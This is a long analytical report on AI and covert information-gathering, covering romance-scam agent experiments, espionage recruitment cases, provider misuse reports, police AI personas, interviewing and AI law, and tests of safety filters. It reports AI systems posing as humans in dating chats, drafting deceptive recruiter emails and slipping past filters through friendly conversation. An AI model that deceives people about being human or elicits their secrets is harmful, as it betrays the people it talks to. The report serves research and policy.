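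Cost may no longer be a barrier to automating romance scams. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt such scams in a simulated world of dating, social-media and email services. They estimate that using mid-sized, openly available models would cost over 90% less than using human labour. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers ran 19 models ten times each, and 21 of the 190 runs (11%) reached a request for a bank transfer. A successful run cost about $0.20 in model fees.

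However, the simulated targets always cooperated. A real target might need weeks of messages and then refuse to pay, and a fraudster would have to cover the cost of every failure. The saving applies to models that a criminal can run privately, whereas the insiders were comparing trafficked labour with paid access to commercial models. Both estimates could have been right at the time.

All 21 successful runs used openly available models. The leading commercial models stopped earlier, and Francis and colleagues conclude that these models' safeguards are robust against such scams. Yet Claude had kept thousands of fake dating conversations going a few months before. The simulated scam ended with an explicit request for money, whereas the dating apps needed Claude only for friendly conversation and collected the money through in-app purchases. The safety filters in Gressel and colleagues' tests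 also failed to flag friendly conversation.

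## Cases from espionage, company break-ins, policing and the courts

Spies and many hackers and detectives want information, so their cases bear more directly on elicitation than those of romance fraudsters, who mainly want money. Nearly all the known cases show only that someone used AI. Stronger cases would show that the AI itself built a relationship with the target, or that it obtained information a human questioner could not have obtained.

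### Two recruitments without AI

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence before chatbots could help with such work. In 2018 he set up a fake consulting company under the name of a prominent American firm and advertised jobs. According to the US Justice Department, 90% of the résumés he received came from American military and government staff with security clearances, and he passed the interesting ones to a Chinese intelligence operative. He also looked for targets on a professional networking site and checked almost every day for new contacts that its algorithm suggested, but he talked to them himself.

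The Standard's *Singaporean Yeo Jun Wei dug up US info for Chinese agents* describes two of the people Yeo cultivated. One was a State Department employee who told Yeo that he was unhappy at work, short of money and worried about retirement. The employee wrote a report on a serving member of the US Cabinet for one or two thousand dollars, although he feared he would lose his pension if he was discovered. The other was an Army officer at the Pentagon. Yeo met him several times and built what the newspaper calls a "good rapport", and the officer confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo then asked him to write reports for supposed clients in Asia.

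The officer's confidences were unrelated to military secrets, but they helped make Yeo someone he could talk to. A chatbot could also have listened to them, but it couldn't have met him in person. Yeo pleaded guilty in July 2020 and agreed to the facts in the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, so the facts of this case are better established than those of most others. The department announced the sentence in *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

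Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, received a much longer sentence, 20 years, for passing national defence information to a Chinese agent, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. A supposed recruiter had first approached him on LinkedIn when he was heavily in debt. Money clearly mattered to both Mallory and the State Department employee, so it is hard to tell how much rapport contributed.

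### False consultants with AI tools

Security agencies say this kind of approach has become common. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that foreign intelligence services were posing online as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former government employees, and it singled out China (NCSC, 2025). That November MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, issued an alert about two recruiters' LinkedIn profiles. The Speaker of the House of Commons told lawmakers that the profiles' users were conducting "outreach at scale" to prepare for long-term relationships (SecurityWeek). According to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*, a minister said the targets also included economists, think-tank consultants and government officials. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations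 a fabrication.

"At scale" doesn't necessarily mean that AI was involved, since Yeo collected many useful résumés with a few job advertisements. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, a bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), describes the whole recruitment process without mentioning AI. The alliance's agencies have identified people who sold information in this way, some of whom lost their jobs or clearances or faced criminal charges.

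In June 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced a case that did involve AI, in which they seized 13 websites, most of them presented as consulting firms. According to an FBI affidavit, the people behind the sites had, since November 2023, advertised vague analyst jobs on ordinary hiring sites, paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed recruits for "insider" material. They used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the firms persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. The people behind the websites have denied that any foreign government was involved.

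If the allegations are true, this operation succeeded and used AI, but the only use of AI that the Justice Department specified was generating photographs. An FBI official referred more broadly to "AI-generated content", which could include messages as well as images. A convincing generated portrait may help a false recruiter get a reply, but a stolen photograph would too, and the people behind the operation also stole real identities. They offered money in return for the information.

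OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and posed as staff of two news outlets and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. The users described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. They had ChatGPT translate their messages into English, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents. Some of the messages appeared on social media as replies to journalists and researchers. OpenAI found too little evidence to judge whether the social engineering worked.

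In a later case, which OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook", ChatGPT wrote the approaches instead of translating them. The users, probably in mainland China, claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They asked ChatGPT for emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, and in one case had it tailor an email to a person's LinkedIn profile. The emails flattered their recipients and offered easy, well-paid work. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI said it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and had found no evidence of replies.

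This table sets the two OpenAI cases against the stages in the Five Eyes bulletin:

| Stage | What a false recruiter does | What OpenAI saw its models do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Ranks applicants by their likely access to sensitive information | Answer general questions about where federal staff work, and look up public information on named people |
| First contact | Advertises jobs and approaches candidates | Write and translate messages |
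| Interview | Talks to the candidate online and asks about contacts or military units | Explain how to install face-swapping software, which nobody is known to have used in a call |
| Trial report | Commissions a harmless-looking paper | Nothing reported |
| Further requests | Asks for more privileged information at a higher price | Translate offers to pay for classified documents |

There is the least evidence of AI use in the middle of the process, when Yeo listened to the officer's troubles. Neither OpenAI case shows a model keeping a relationship going for weeks, as happened with the fake dating apps.

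AI may still have changed who can do this work. Yeo could talk to Americans in fluent English, whereas the people behind VAGue Focus relied on a model for it, as many workers in scam compounds do. The Five Eyes bulletin lists spelling and grammatical mistakes in a recruiter's profile or advertisement as a warning sign, but this sign is becoming less useful. Its other warning signs, such as a company with almost no history or an expert's job that requires little experience, should stay useful for longer because they don't depend on how well the recruiter writes.

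### Company break-ins

Hackers don't always need rapport. In 2025 the American cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk. Clorox alleged that in August 2023 a hacker phoned the help desk and asked for passwords, and that staff gave them out without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant blamed Clorox's own security. If Clorox's account is right, a short call from a stranger was enough, so a similar break-in using an AI voice wouldn't show that the AI was necessary.

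Most of what providers have reported about companies concerns the first message to a target. OpenAI disabled accounts whose users had drafted persuasive emails to academic and industry contacts in several languages, and concluded that the users mainly wanted to do their existing work a little more efficiently. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported on Chinese-language accounts whose users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and in American universities and think tanks. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering, told reporters in October 2025 that every case his team had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". His statement covered only the cases OpenAI had caught, and models have improved a great deal since.

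Fake employees come closer to a lasting relationship. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's June 2025 report, describes a scheme to get remote IT jobs by deception. Two months later, Anthropic described North Korean workers who had won and kept jobs at large American companies with Claude's help. They seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without it. Their colleagues were therefore dealing every day with people whose messages an AI had largely written, and would naturally have discussed the company's work with them.

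This is better evidence than the espionage cases that AI can help sustain a working relationship, but it is not good evidence of elicitation. A person still decided what to send, and Anthropic described the purpose mainly as earning money for the North Korean state. Employees also receive confidential information as part of the job, so it would be hard to tell which facts, if any, a worker had drawn out through conversation.

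Impersonators of senior officials have used AI for something more like rapport-building. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impersonators were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages to current and former US officials and their contacts, aiming to establish rapport before getting into their personal accounts. In July, news organisations obtained a State Department cable about someone who had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

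A voice message can make a stranger seem familiar, but it can't respond to what the target says. A fraud against the engineering company Arup had the same limitation. Hong Kong police reported in 2024 that an employee had transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with AI-generated versions of senior colleagues. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance and that the figures on screen barely interacted with the employee. AI was central to the deception, which would have been very hard to stage with actors, but the fraudsters wanted a payment rather than information.

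### AI in police work

Some police forces have bought AI personas to talk to suspects online. In April 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported on Overwatch, a product from the American company Massive Blue. The company's documents described invented characters, including a protester, a sex worker and a child, that could exchange messages with suspected traffickers and other people of interest to police. Pinal County in Arizona had agreed to pay $360,000 for it from a state grant meant for fighting human trafficking.

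The sheriff's office told the reporters that the product was supporting several investigations but that no arrests had followed. Nearby Yuma County tried it under a $10,000 contract in 2023 and didn't renew because it did not meet the county's needs. Police therefore paid for AI intended to build relationships with suspects, but these facts don't show that any suspect confided in it. The lack of arrests doesn't prove that the product failed, since trafficking investigations can take years, but Yuma County would probably have been keener to keep it if it had been obtaining valuable admissions.

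Covert personas raise legal questions, and outsiders can't easily judge their results because police have good reasons not to publish conversations from an open investigation. Even an arrest might not show that the AI was effective. If an officer took over from the persona halfway through, whoever wrote the case file might credit the AI with an admission that the officer obtained.

Other police uses of language models support interviews rather than replace them. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder and colleagues identify 15 tasks that models could do for police in England and Wales within about five years. Eight concern witnesses and victims during an investigation, and none of those eight involves a model conducting the interview. A model might instead suggest questions about a particular offence, turn a transcript into a chronological statement, or list the legal points that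 a statement has yet to address.

These tools could still affect what a witness appears to have said. Calder and colleagues give the example of a model that adds something to a statement and makes a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. An addition could also weaken a strong case, because a defence lawyer who found it could cast doubt on an honest witness. Calder and colleagues know of one evaluation of such a tool, a trial by Hertfordshire police of software that drafts witness statements. The evaluators compared the software's statements with ones people had written from different material, which makes it difficult to know what the software had added or left out.

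A case that *Forbes* reported in October 2025 shows how much a human officer can still learn in an ordinary chat. American investigators were looking for the administrator of websites that carried child-abuse material. While exchanging messages with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, which were harmless. The government then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on the account, the first known warrant of its kind. But investigators apparently identified him from what he had told the agent about himself, including that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. The agent's conversation with him was elicitation in the narrow sense, and ChatGPT was only one of the subjects they discussed.

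### Confessions that nobody asked for

People also tell chatbots about crimes when no one is trying to draw the information out of them. In August 2025 someone damaged 17 cars in a parking area at Missouri State University. Police searched a student's phone and found that he had described the damage to ChatGPT shortly after it happened and asked how much trouble he was in. Prosecutors charged him and cited the conversation along with location data and security footage.

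Two months later federal prosecutors in California charged a man with starting a fire on New Year's Day 2025 that later became the Palisades fire, one of the most destructive in Los Angeles' history. They said that around the time he was calling the emergency services, he had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. They argued that he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation.

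OpenAI's investigators have benefited from similar candour. While studying the Cambodian group behind the fake dating service for Indonesian men, they found that individual users had told ChatGPT they worked in scams. In one example from OpenAI, a user asking for tax advice stated their occupation as "scammer".

All of these people wanted advice from a chatbot, and the service kept a record. From their point of view, the harm came from who could read that record later. The chatbots weren't seeking information on someone else's behalf, unlike a police persona that asks about a crime or a customer-service bot with hidden instructions to record a user's plans. A chatbot that asks a natural follow-up question may draw out further details, but that alone doesn't make it an agent of the police.

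The cases fit one finding from the experiments with AI interviewers: people seem to react more to a live audience than to someone who might read their words later. A student who asks a chatbot how much trouble he is in probably isn't thinking that a detective might read the question. But the cases can't show that a chatbot's manner mattered, because people have also typed incriminating questions into search engines for years, and search engines don't offer sympathy.

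Unlike many accounts of a police interview, a chat log records both sides, so a court can see whether the user or the chatbot supplied a detail. It is still a weaker confession than it may look, because somebody else may have used the account, or the user may have been writing fiction, as many users of companion chatbots do. The question about cigarettes is an admission only under the prosecutors' theory of why he asked it. These weaknesses are also why the other evidence against the student in the Missouri case matters.

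### What the case reports leave out

Providers usually learn about an operation because its users made a mistake or stood out. The people behind VAGue Focus left Chinese characters in the menu of their English-language website. One user in the Nimbus Hub case said they were a beginner and asked for simple instructions. A more skilled team would be less likely to appear in a threat report, and a target who never notices the operation won't report it.

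An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are careless and 20 are careful. Four of the careless ones and ten of the careful ones succeed, so the overall success rate is 14%. If investigators catch half of the careless operations and a tenth of the careful ones, they will see 42 operations and about three successes, or 7%. Their reports would be accurate, but anyone who took them as typical would estimate the success rate at half its real level.

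Each provider also sees only its own service. OpenAI found that some users moved between several companies' models, and that others asked for text which they later edited or posted elsewhere. The user of one ChatGPT account, linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described an effort involving hundreds of staff and AI models run on the organisation's own computers, where their use leaves no record with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT. Investigators could not explain why the operators had chosen an American model.

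The provider sees mostly the users' own words. Staff who write progress reports for a manager have a reason to exaggerate, and a draft email doesn't prove that anyone received it. Scammers posing as lawyers had ChatGPT translate messages to and from their victims, so OpenAI could see that real conversations were taking place. OpenAI did not describe any replies in the VAGue Focus or Nimbus Hub cases. That is some evidence that few people answered, but the users may have read replies without help or pasted them into another tool.

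Innocent and hostile requests can also look alike. OpenAI noted that the Nimbus Hub requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment. In its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI explained that it looks for patterns in how people behave rather than at single exchanges with a model. This helps with a network that runs several false firms, but it would help less with one patient operator who asked for a friendly reply to a new contact every few days.

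Organisations also have reasons to exaggerate. A security agency gets more attention for a case involving AI than for another fake consultancy, and a provider that publishes its successes looks vigilant. Providers may also prefer to play down their models' effect. Readers can allow for this by separating what an organisation observed from what it concluded. In the case of the 13 seized websites, the observation was that photographs were AI-generated.

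Even with complete records, it would be hard to show that AI obtained information a human could not have. Investigators would need to know what the same target would have told a skilled recruiter, which Yeo's results suggest is often quite a lot. It would be easier to show that AI let one operator cultivate many more people. Investigators could use seized message archives, if these recorded which replies a model had written, how many conversations each worker supervised and what each target disclosed. None of the agencies or companies has published such a count for an espionage case.

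## Laws, professional standards and company rules

Lawmakers and police forces wrote most rules on questioning with human interviewers in mind. A ban on false promises works just as well when software asks the questions, but a duty to stop when a witness looks unwell assumes that the interviewer can see the witness.

### Interviewing standards

Police in England and Wales use a framework called PEACE, a standard example of the information-gathering approach. It is named after its five phases: planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closure; and evaluation. The College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013), official guidance last updated in 2022, adds seven principles. Interviewers should seek accurate and reliable accounts, start without prejudice and test what people tell them against other evidence. They may keep asking after the first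 answer, as long as they are not unfair or oppressive.

That last principle relies on human limits. An AI could rephrase one question for hours without sending a harsh message, so a police force using one would have to decide for itself how much repetition is too much.

The Méndez Principles, formally the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, recommend a similar approach worldwide. Juan Méndez called for such standards in 2016, when he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, and a committee of 15 experts adopted them in 2021. The principles are not a treaty, but the UN bases its interviewing manual for UN police partly on them.

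The principles define an interview as a structured conversation in which one person seeks information from another. Read literally, this definition excludes software. But the principles apply to police, military and intelligence officers and anyone else acting in an official capacity, so the sensible reading is that officials who deploy an AI interviewer are still responsible for the interview. The principles don't cover fraudsters or private recruiters, whether or not they use AI.

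Some of the requirements would be easy for an AI interviewer to meet, and others very hard:

| Requirement | With an AI interviewer |
|---|---|
| Record the whole interview | Easy, since the software can log every word |
| Explain the person's rights and check that they understand | Possible, though a confused person may just agree |
| Avoid cues that signal agreement or disagreement | Difficult, because language models tend to agree with people |
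| Watch the person's physical and mental state | Impossible from text alone, except where it shows in the words |
| Stop and give a warning if a witness becomes a suspect | The software must recognise the change in the middle of a conversation |
| Show genuine empathy, and find common ground without false pretences | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because of the word "genuine". A chatbot can build professional rapport, but the Méndez Principles describe empathy as involving emotional capacities as well as thought, so it is hard to argue that sympathetic wording is enough. The ban on false pretences is clearer, since a chatbot that claims to have grown up in the suspect's home town breaks it.

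Suspects under the English caution need not say anything, but a court may draw a negative inference if they later rely on a fact they did not mention when questioned. Under the Méndez Principles, interviewers should draw no negative inference from silence at all. Section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allows the court's inference when a constable, or someone else with a duty to investigate offences, asks the questions. A chatbot can recite the caution, but it is neither of these. Prosecutors could claim that an officer was asking through the chatbot, but a suspect who ignored it would have a good argument against this.

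English law on excluding confessions is easier to apply to AI. If the defence raises the issue, prosecutors must prove that a confession did not result from oppression, or from anything "said or done" that was likely to make it unreliable. Those words do not require a human speaker, so a court could exclude a confession that a chatbot obtained by playing down the consequences.

American courts are more permissive about how police get suspects to talk. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 paper by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, updated a 2010 scientific review of false confessions. It found that courts seldom treat a confession as involuntary because police used psychological techniques, even deceptive ones. It also concluded that Miranda warnings, which tell suspects in custody about their rights to silence and a lawyer, fail to protect them. False confessions also occur in Europe, where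 they were involved in 37% of the 136 exonerations in a new registry.

Kassin and colleagues made seven recommendations, and AI would change how several of them work:

- **Record every interview in full, with a neutral camera angle.** A chat log does most of this, but a court would also need the system prompt and the version of the model to know what the software was trying to do.
- **Require evidence-based suspicion before an interrogation.** Officers' time already limits how many people they can interrogate. AI removes that limit, so the legal threshold would matter more.
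- **Restrict detention time, false evidence and hints of leniency.** Police could build these limits into the software, but would have to test whether it kept to them.
- **Use a science-based method of interviewing.** GPT-4 had trouble keeping to one in simulated interviews with children.
- **Provide lawyers for young and vulnerable suspects.** This depends on someone recognising that a suspect is vulnerable.
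- **Keep confessions from witnesses and forensic examiners.** A force that used one model, with one case file, for both interviews and forensic summaries would undermine this.

The seventh would let people who falsely confessed receive compensation, which has little to do with who asked the questions.

The suspicion requirement also protects the public. Kassin and colleagues describe a study of 109 offenders who escaped prosecution while innocent people were convicted in their place. Of these, 102 committed a further 337 offences, including 43 homicides. A police force that used AI to question thousands of people on weak grounds could get more false confessions, even if each interview were no worse than before.

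### Covert questioning by the state

Interviewing standards are written for cases where people know they are being interviewed. The UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, by contrast, covers the use of covert human intelligence sources, such as informants and undercover officers. Section 26 defines a source in terms very close to elicitation in the narrow sense, as a person who forms or maintains a relationship for the hidden purpose of obtaining information, or who covertly uses a relationship to obtain it.

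A senior officer must first decide that using the source is proportionate and necessary, for instance to detect crime. One officer then deals with the source day to day and looks after their safety and welfare, while another oversees the arrangement.

Because the definition refers to a person, an AI persona can't easily be a source itself. The officer who sets it up might be the source, if the officer is seen as maintaining the relationship through software. Or police could treat the persona as covert surveillance, which the Act regulates separately. A superintendent can authorise that, but deploying an undercover officer needs an assistant chief constable's approval. A force that classed the persona as surveillance would therefore get approval more easily, even though the target would experience the same friendship.

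Authorisation doesn't guarantee that a court will admit what the target reveals. In *R v Christou* (1992), undercover officers ran a jeweller's shop and bought stolen goods from the people who came in. The Court of Appeal allowed the evidence, but warned police not to evade the rules on interviews by questioning suspects about offences while undercover. In *R v Bryce* (1992), it objected to an undercover officer's questions about how recently a car had been stolen. A court would be more likely to admit a conversation in which a persona chats about prices than one in which it asks where the goods came from.

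The United States has no comparable general statute on undercover work, although agencies have their own approval rules. The main limits come from the Constitution. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), police put an undercover agent in a jail with Lloyd Perkins, who was there on an unrelated charge. The agent asked Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone, and Perkins described a murder. The Supreme Court held that the agent didn't have to give Miranda warnings, because a suspect who thinks he is talking to another prisoner doesn't feel the pressure of a police interrogation.

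This reasoning depends on what the suspect believes about the listener, so it would probably cover an AI persona too. It would not cover police who openly used an AI interviewer to question a suspect at the station, because the suspect would know that the police were asking and the reason for the warnings would apply in full.

The rule changes once prosecutors have formally charged someone. In *Massiah v. United States* (1964), a man on bail talked about his case in a co-defendant's car, not knowing that the co-defendant was cooperating with the government and that an agent was listening by radio. The Supreme Court excluded his statements because the government had deliberately drawn them out without his lawyer. In *Kuhlmann v. Wilson* (1986), the Court held that an informant who only listens does not break this rule.

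A chatbot tends to ask natural follow-up questions, which could amount to deliberate elicitation even if no officer had told it to ask about the crime. The protection also applies offence by offence, so police running a persona with hundreds of targets would have to track which offences each target had been charged with and keep the software from discussing those offences.

One can argue that the law should treat AI personas, such as those Pinal County bought, as undercover agents. A target who confides in a supposed friend loses the same privacy whether the friend is an officer or a model. If only human agents needed approval, police could avoid scrutiny by automating the work. Existing undercover law also has useful requirements that could apply to AI personas, including necessity, proportionality and a named officer in charge.

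However, much of that law exists to protect the source, and software doesn't need protection from reprisals. An undercover officer can refuse an improper order, face discipline and explain under cross-examination why he asked a question. A model can't do these things in a way a court could rely on, and calling it an agent might let the officers behind it avoid blame. Whoever approves the use of one human agent also assumes that the agent can befriend only a limited number of people.

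The label would bring in safeguards in Britain, but in the United States it would mostly bring in the permission that *Perkins* gives, with no limit on scale. It seems better to require the approval that an undercover operation would need, hold a named officer responsible for everything the persona writes, and cap the number of people it may contact.

### The EU AI Act

The rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. National Law Review and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) give the same new date for the high-risk category.

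| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including some police tools | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment left the wording of the manipulation ban alone. The ban applies only when a system meets all of these conditions:

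- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

Elicitation often meets the first condition but fails a later one. The reciprocal chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial promised confidentiality, and a data thief's chatbot that did the same would be deceptive. But a regulator would struggle to show significant harm from the everyday facts that most people in the trial disclosed. The third condition also fits poorly, because someone who unintentionally reveals a fact while correcting a chatbot's mistake may not have made a decision.

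A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It might protect someone a recruiter approached because they were heavily in debt. It less clearly covers loneliness, which romance fraudsters look for. Neither ban has an exception for police, but the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them.

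Article 50 of the EU AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu), requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how it wants regulators to apply this rule. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". A system must also say it is an AI when someone asks. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may grow attached to a chatbot or are in distress.

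These guidelines go beyond the AI label by requiring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as handling correspondence) to reveal whom they are acting for. That would seriously hinder a false recruiter. But the Act itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, and William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

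The duty does not cover AI-written messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation, a gap that suits fraudsters. Workers in scam compounds who paste in ChatGPT's translations would be exempt. Staff at the fake dating apps, who picked one of three suggested replies, are a less clear case, because a regulator would have to decide whether a click counts as proper review.

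Police are exempt from the Article 50 duty to disclose an AI system when the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, with appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. The European Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. The authorising law does not have to mention AI, so a country's existing law on undercover work may be enough. The exemption covers only the duty to disclose, so national rules on evidence and suspects' rights still apply.

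The exemption does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. A police chatbot that takes complaints must identify itself as AI, and so must a virtual assistant that witnesses use to submit statements. On this wording, a closed system that police use only with people they have summoned might still be exempt, although police would have little reason to hide the AI from a cooperative witness.

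For law enforcement, the high-risk category lists tools such as polygraphs, systems that assess the reliability of evidence, and systems that profile people during an investigation. Software that only asks questions and records the answers is not listed unless it also scores how truthful a witness seems. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. AI that evaluates job candidates is also high-risk, so many automated job interviews will face stricter rules than a police chatbot that only takes statements.

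In Britain, where the Act does not apply, *Responsible AI in criminal justice* found that police had high-level guidance on using AI, but that there was a gap in guidance on specific, practical risks to cases.

### State laws and data protection

American states have mostly regulated whether people are told they are talking to a chatbot. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law doesn't cover using a bot that passes as human only to learn where someone works. Utah's rules apply more directly to gathering information. Businesses there must disclose that they are using AI when a consumer clearly asks, and people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges, which include those that collect health or financial data.

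Newer laws cover companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are children. Both states require operators to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. Neither law limits what a companion may ask, so an operator can give the required notices and still store everything the user confides.

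Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specified and explicit purpose, and must tell people who it is, what the purpose is and who will receive the data. The organisation also needs a legal basis, such as consent, which counts only if it is freely given, specific and informed. For health data and other sensitive categories, it needs explicit consent or another special justification.

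A support chatbot can comply with a law that requires it to identify itself as AI while following hidden instructions to record customers' plans. If those plans include personal data, the chatbot breaks the GDPR, because customers were told about only one of its two purposes. The European Commission confirms that an AI notice does not replace the information that data-protection law requires. The design of an unreleased product is usually not personal data, however, so the customer's employer would have to rely on trade-secret law instead.

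Police in the EU work under a separate directive. It also requires a specified purpose for collecting data, but it lets countries delay notifying people if notice would obstruct an investigation. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, although regulators can act against companies that mislead consumers about how they use data.

### What AI companies prohibit

The large AI companies ban much of this conduct in their terms of use. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits scams, impersonation, and compiling people's private information without their authorisation. It also requires the company's approval for intelligence work. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits soliciting private information without permission and using its models to convince people that they are talking to a human. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits impersonating an individual to deceive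 and tracking people without their consent, but allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

Anthropic's rule covers any pretence of being human, including posing as an invented person. Google's impersonation rule concerns individuals, so it applies less clearly to an invented recruiter, though Google also bans deceptive conduct more generally.

Such policies can reach people whom the law can't, because a company can close an account in another country without proving a crime. But the target of a deception is not a party to the contract and may never learn that the company closed the account. The policies also depend on detection, and the studio behind the fake dating apps ran thousands of characters on Claude despite Anthropic's rule against posing as human. And a company has no account to close when someone runs an openly available model on their own computers.

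### Three deployments compared

The case of the engineer whose company lost its prototypes can show how these rules combine. Suppose she lives in an EU country and three AI systems are operating in December 2026. A university's AI openly interviews her for a study of workplace security. A police AI poses as a buyer and messages a man suspected of selling the prototypes. A competitor's AI poses as a recruiter and asks her about her current project.

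| | Research interviewer | Police persona | False recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it say it is an AI? | Yes, unless the system exists solely for research | No, if national law authorises the operation with safeguards | Yes, unless a person reviews and sends the messages |
| Does the manipulation ban apply? | Very unlikely | Possibly, if its tactics impair judgement and cause significant harm | Possibly, if significant harm is likely |
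| What must it explain about the data? | Who is collecting it and why | Little at first, under the police directive | Who is collecting it and why, which would end the deception |
| Which other rules matter most? | Research ethics | Undercover law and the right to silence | Fraud and trade-secret law |
| Do company policies allow it? | Normally | Only if the provider's terms or a special agreement permit it | No |

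The research exemption in the first row is broader than it may seem. The European Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human, which would be impossible if the AI had to announce itself. An ethics committee can still require researchers to tell participants afterwards. The committee should also consider the engineer's employer. She can consent to sharing her own data but not her company's secrets, and an AI that asks for more detail after every answer may lead her to reveal them. The university could instruct the AI to change the subject when she mentions unreleased work.

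How the law treats the police persona depends on where the suspect is in the legal process. Before his arrest, the police could probably use what he says about the sale. If he has been arrested and has refused to answer questions, instructing the persona to press him would raise the same objection as in *Allan v. United Kingdom* (2002). In that case, police had coached an informant to question a suspect who was staying silent in custody, and the European Court of Human Rights found that this undermined his right to silence. In the United States, *Massiah* would protect him once prosecutors had charged him with the theft.

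The false recruiter breaks the most rules and has the least reason to care about them. If the competitor has a European office, a data-protection authority can investigate it, and the engineer's employer can sue. If the recruiter works for a foreign intelligence service, a fine for failing to label a chatbot would matter little, and prosecutors would turn to espionage law. Jun Wei Yeo's offence was acting as an agent of a foreign power without notifying the US government, regardless of how he had persuaded people to talk.

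## Tests of safeguards and ways to evaluate models

Fraudsters and foreign intelligence services can ignore a law that requires a chatbot to identify itself. Technical safeguards run by the company that supplies the model might still stop them. Researchers have tested several kinds, which performed worst against conversation that was merely friendly.

### Why filters miss friendly conversation

Safety filters flag or block messages that contain harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three available to developers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They couldn't ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-fraud dialogues. Each dialogue covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day and no theft. Three specialists in this kind of fraud checked 40% of the dialogues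 for realism.

GPT-4.1 also generated 250 dialogues of each of three kinds: tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
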